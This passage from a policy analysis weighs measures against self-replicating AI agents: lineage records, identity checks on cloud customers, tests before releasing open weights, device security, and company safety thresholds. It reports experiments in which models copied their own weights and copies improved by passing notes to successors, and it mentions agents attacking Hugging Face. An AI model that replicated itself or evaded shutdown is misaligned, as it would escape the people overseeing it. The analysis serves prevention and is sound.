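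None of these conditions would stop a criminal, who won't apply for approval. They would mainly prevent accidents at companies that follow rules. That is still worth doing, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to a large and well-known company.

### What copies inherit

Selection depends on inherited differences, so people can also slow it by controlling what one copy passes to the next. The clearest evidence for this comes from Anthropic's replication tests, in which copies of the small model Qwen3.5-9B left notes for their successors. According to Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI*, the success rate rose from 45% to 84% by the fifth generation.

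If each copy's chance of reproducing rose in the same proportion, R would nearly double. A population that would soon die out with an R of 0.6 could then grow, because its R would be about 1.1. The model's weights did not change between generations, so deleting the notes would presumably have removed most of the improvement.

An agent's owner could delete its notes regularly, but the agent would be much less useful if it kept forgetting its instructions. A less restrictive rule would let an agent keep its memory but not pass it to a new copy until a person had reviewed it. This would be slow for a company with thousands of agents, and a person skimming a long file could easily miss an important sentence.

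Rana and Singh suggest instead requiring developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records of each version's prompts, memory, tools, adapters, merges, reward models and settings. Investigators who found an unknown copy could then compare it with the records to see where it came from and what had changed. They could also tell whether a population was reproducing or somebody kept restocking it.

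The records would also create a security risk. A personal assistant's memory may contain medical details, passwords and private messages, and a full history of it would tempt thieves. A developer could instead keep short digital fingerprints of the memory files, which would show whether two copies had the same memory but not what was in it. Neither sort of record would cover an agent that a hobbyist had built from free software.

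### Renting computers

An agent that doesn't steal its computing power has to rent it. Hosting companies could check who their customers are, as banks do, and in January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The best evidence for this measure is that the models failed to pass an identity check in AISI's tests, though checks that rely on a photograph may not work for long.

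Identity checks also take up honest customers' time, reduce their privacy, and shut out some people who lack documents. They don't stop someone from using a stolen account, or from renting a server in their own name and handing it to an agent.

Such a person might later die, go to prison or lose interest. In *Focus areas for The Anthropic Institute*, Anthropic (2026) asks whether the law on abandoned ships could help with agents that run without human oversight. It also asks whether agents could have a unique identity that they report reliably even when nobody controls them.

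In countries that have joined a 2007 convention on wrecks, owners of larger ships must carry insurance to cover the cost of removing a wreck. A similar requirement for owners of agents would give insurers a reason to ask, before anything went wrong, how the owner would switch the agent off. The requirement would raise the price of legal agents, and people who release illegal ones would ignore it. An identity kept in a text file would also be easy for the agent or anyone else to change.

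### Publishing weights

Publishing a model's weights is the hardest of these steps to reverse. In the experiments by Palisade Research and Fudan University, every model that copied its own weights was an open-weight model. The models' developers could not have stopped those copies from running and still can't.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) already counts releasing a model's weights as a change that can require a new safety assessment. It also says testers should fine-tune the model (train it further) before releasing its weights, because somebody trying to misuse it could do the same. Developers could add a replication test to this assessment and offer the model on their own servers while waiting for the results.

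A test would be much less restrictive than a ban, because many small models could pass it. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, most of the models never managed to copy themselves. But a model that can't copy itself today may be able to next year with a better agent program, and by then its weights will have been public for a year. Testers would therefore have to leave a generous safety margin, which would hold back some harmless models too.

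Delaying the release of model weights harms the people who would use them. Universities and small companies use open-weight models because they can study and adapt them, and hospitals may prefer them because patients' data can stay in the building. If only a few large companies could run strong models, those companies would also become more powerful. Delaying release in one country achieves little if somebody publishes a similar model elsewhere, so this measure depends on international agreement more than any of the others.

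### Securing connected devices

Every virtual device in Anthropic's spreading test let anyone connect without a password. A unique password on each device would force an agent to find another way in, which a capable agent could still do. But easy ways in matter a great deal in practice. Mirai took over hundreds of thousands of cameras and routers with a list of only about 60 common usernames and passwords.

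Old devices that no longer get updates are a bigger problem. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers to fix security flaws, normally for at least five years after a sale. Its main duties are due to apply from December 2027. The act will make cheap devices somewhat more expensive and, like Britain's password law, won't help with older ones.

Better device security is the easiest precaution to recommend, because it would protect people from ordinary criminals even if no AI agent ever copied itself in the wild. Justifying it doesn't require predicting what AI will be able to do.

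### Self-replication as a red line

Researchers asked for limits on self-copying AI long before any AI agent could copy itself. The Asilomar AI Principles of 2017 call for strict safety and control measures on systems that could rapidly improve or multiply themselves. Pan and colleagues describe the principles as warning that these abilities would be enough for AI to outsmart humanity, which is a stronger claim than the principles make.

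In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a stricter rule, that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". Two months later, governments meeting in Seoul named replication without human permission as one way an AI system might evade oversight. The EU's AI Act, adopted the same year, mentions models that copy themselves in its preamble, but the preamble creates no duties.

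The Beijing line is based on what a system can do, so the open-weight models that copied themselves in experiments have arguably crossed it already. Nothing happened as a result, because the scientists had no power to enforce it. A line based on behaviour, such as copying outside a test without permission, would be easier to defend today, but a population might already exist by the time a system crossed it.

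Companies have given replication less weight in their own safety rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) records that in October 2024 the company stopped using replication as a trigger for stricter safeguards and introduced a checkpoint instead. A model reaches the checkpoint when it can do a wide range of programming tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. Anthropic would then aim to be close to meeting its stricter security standard, publish an update and start testing for more advanced abilities.

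Anthropic said it had set the original trigger while it was still working out what the threats were, and had since concluded that replication "at the levels we initially considered" did not call for the stricter standard. It gave this explanation in a few sentences, without the evidence behind them, and a critic in the discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* wrongly complained that it had given none. The policy also describes a more serious danger, AI systems that earn money and run copies of themselves in "large-scale, hard-to-shut-down operations", but sets no threshold for it.

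Pan and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that Anthropic placed self-replication at the highest risk level, but that description was already five months out of date. Anthropic (2026) described version 3.0, the February rewrite, in general terms, as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Air and colleagues say this version dropped replication from the thresholds. The version list that Anthropic (2026) keeps online runs to 3.3, from May, and its summaries of the later changes don't mention restoring it.

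OpenAI took a similar path. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published in December 2023, counted self-replication with minimal human instruction as a critical risk, according to Pan and colleagues. The second version, published in April 2025, stopped tracking replication and left it as a subject for research. OpenAI said at the time that its account of how replication would cause severe harm was "not yet sufficiently mature".

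OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists five criteria a danger must meet to be tracked. The danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable, meaning that no feasible measure could repair the harm.

Replication seems to meet the last criterion, since an established population might be very hard to remove. It is also measurable, as AISI showed when it published RepliBench in the same month. It is less clear that replication is severe enough. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and there is little evidence that a population of copies would cause that much harm. OpenAI could also argue that it already tracks the most dangerous replicators, because an agent that spreads by breaking into computers falls under cybersecurity, but this leaves out agents that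 rent computers or fund themselves through fraud.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, objected to the whole approach because he thinks it is hopeless to defend only against dangers one can describe in detail, particularly when the danger is autonomous replication. The Rio rule supports him up to a point, because an incomplete account of how a danger would cause harm is a form of scientific uncertainty. This doesn't mean a company should stop a release over every vague danger. But running a replication test and publishing the result costs very little compared with training a model, and would let outsiders see the ability grow.

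Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (June 2026) proposes a legal requirement for large developers to test for four dangers that are severe and "difficult to reverse", including loss of control. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report serious incidents to the government within 15 days.

The proposal has two gaps for replicators. Loss of control counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Theft of a covered model's weights also counts, but a population that ran on public weights and had hurt nobody probably wouldn't count, even though its first weeks are the best time to remove it.

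The other gap is about size, because the duties apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ calculations and that either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with 27 billion parameters, like the one in Palisade's chain across three continents, would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the limit. Alibaba reported using about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models. A company that made only models of this size could therefore escape the duties. Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on ability may make sense later.

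### Preparing for replicators that stay

In October 2026, Anthropic called for preparation as well as prevention. *Anthropic warns AI could soon self-replicate across everyday smart devices*, in Tom's Guide, reports that the company wants people to harden their systems and get ready for replicators that will not go away.

Anthropic gave this warning even though it had dropped replication from its own thresholds. Those thresholds apply to Anthropic's models, and the replicators it expects soonest would run on small open-weight models, many of them from other companies. Keeping the old threshold would have done little to stop those replicators, though it might have made the warning more convincing.

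The Indian Express quotes Anthropic as saying that a realistic worst case would involve a mixture of models, hardware and ways of copying. If so, no single precaution would be enough, because identity checks don't affect agents running on stolen television boxes, nor do better passwords affect agents that rent their hardware.

Preparation would include agreements with Internet providers to isolate infected customers, ways to recognise the traffic of an AI worm, and a decision about who is in charge. There is good evidence for isolation, which worked well against Mirai in the Dutch trial, but almost none yet for detecting AI worms. The officials in RAND's exercises had no plan to follow, so even having a written plan would be an improvement. According to Anthropic's June proposals, resilience in general takes years to build and "cannot be stood up in a crisis".

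Governments may treat permanence as inevitable and stop trying to prevent the first release, even though prevention would probably cost much less than living with the result. They may also spend money on a threat that never arrives. They can limit that waste by starting with measures that help in other emergencies too. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its network is better prepared for an outage, whether an AI agent, a criminal or a faulty update causes it.
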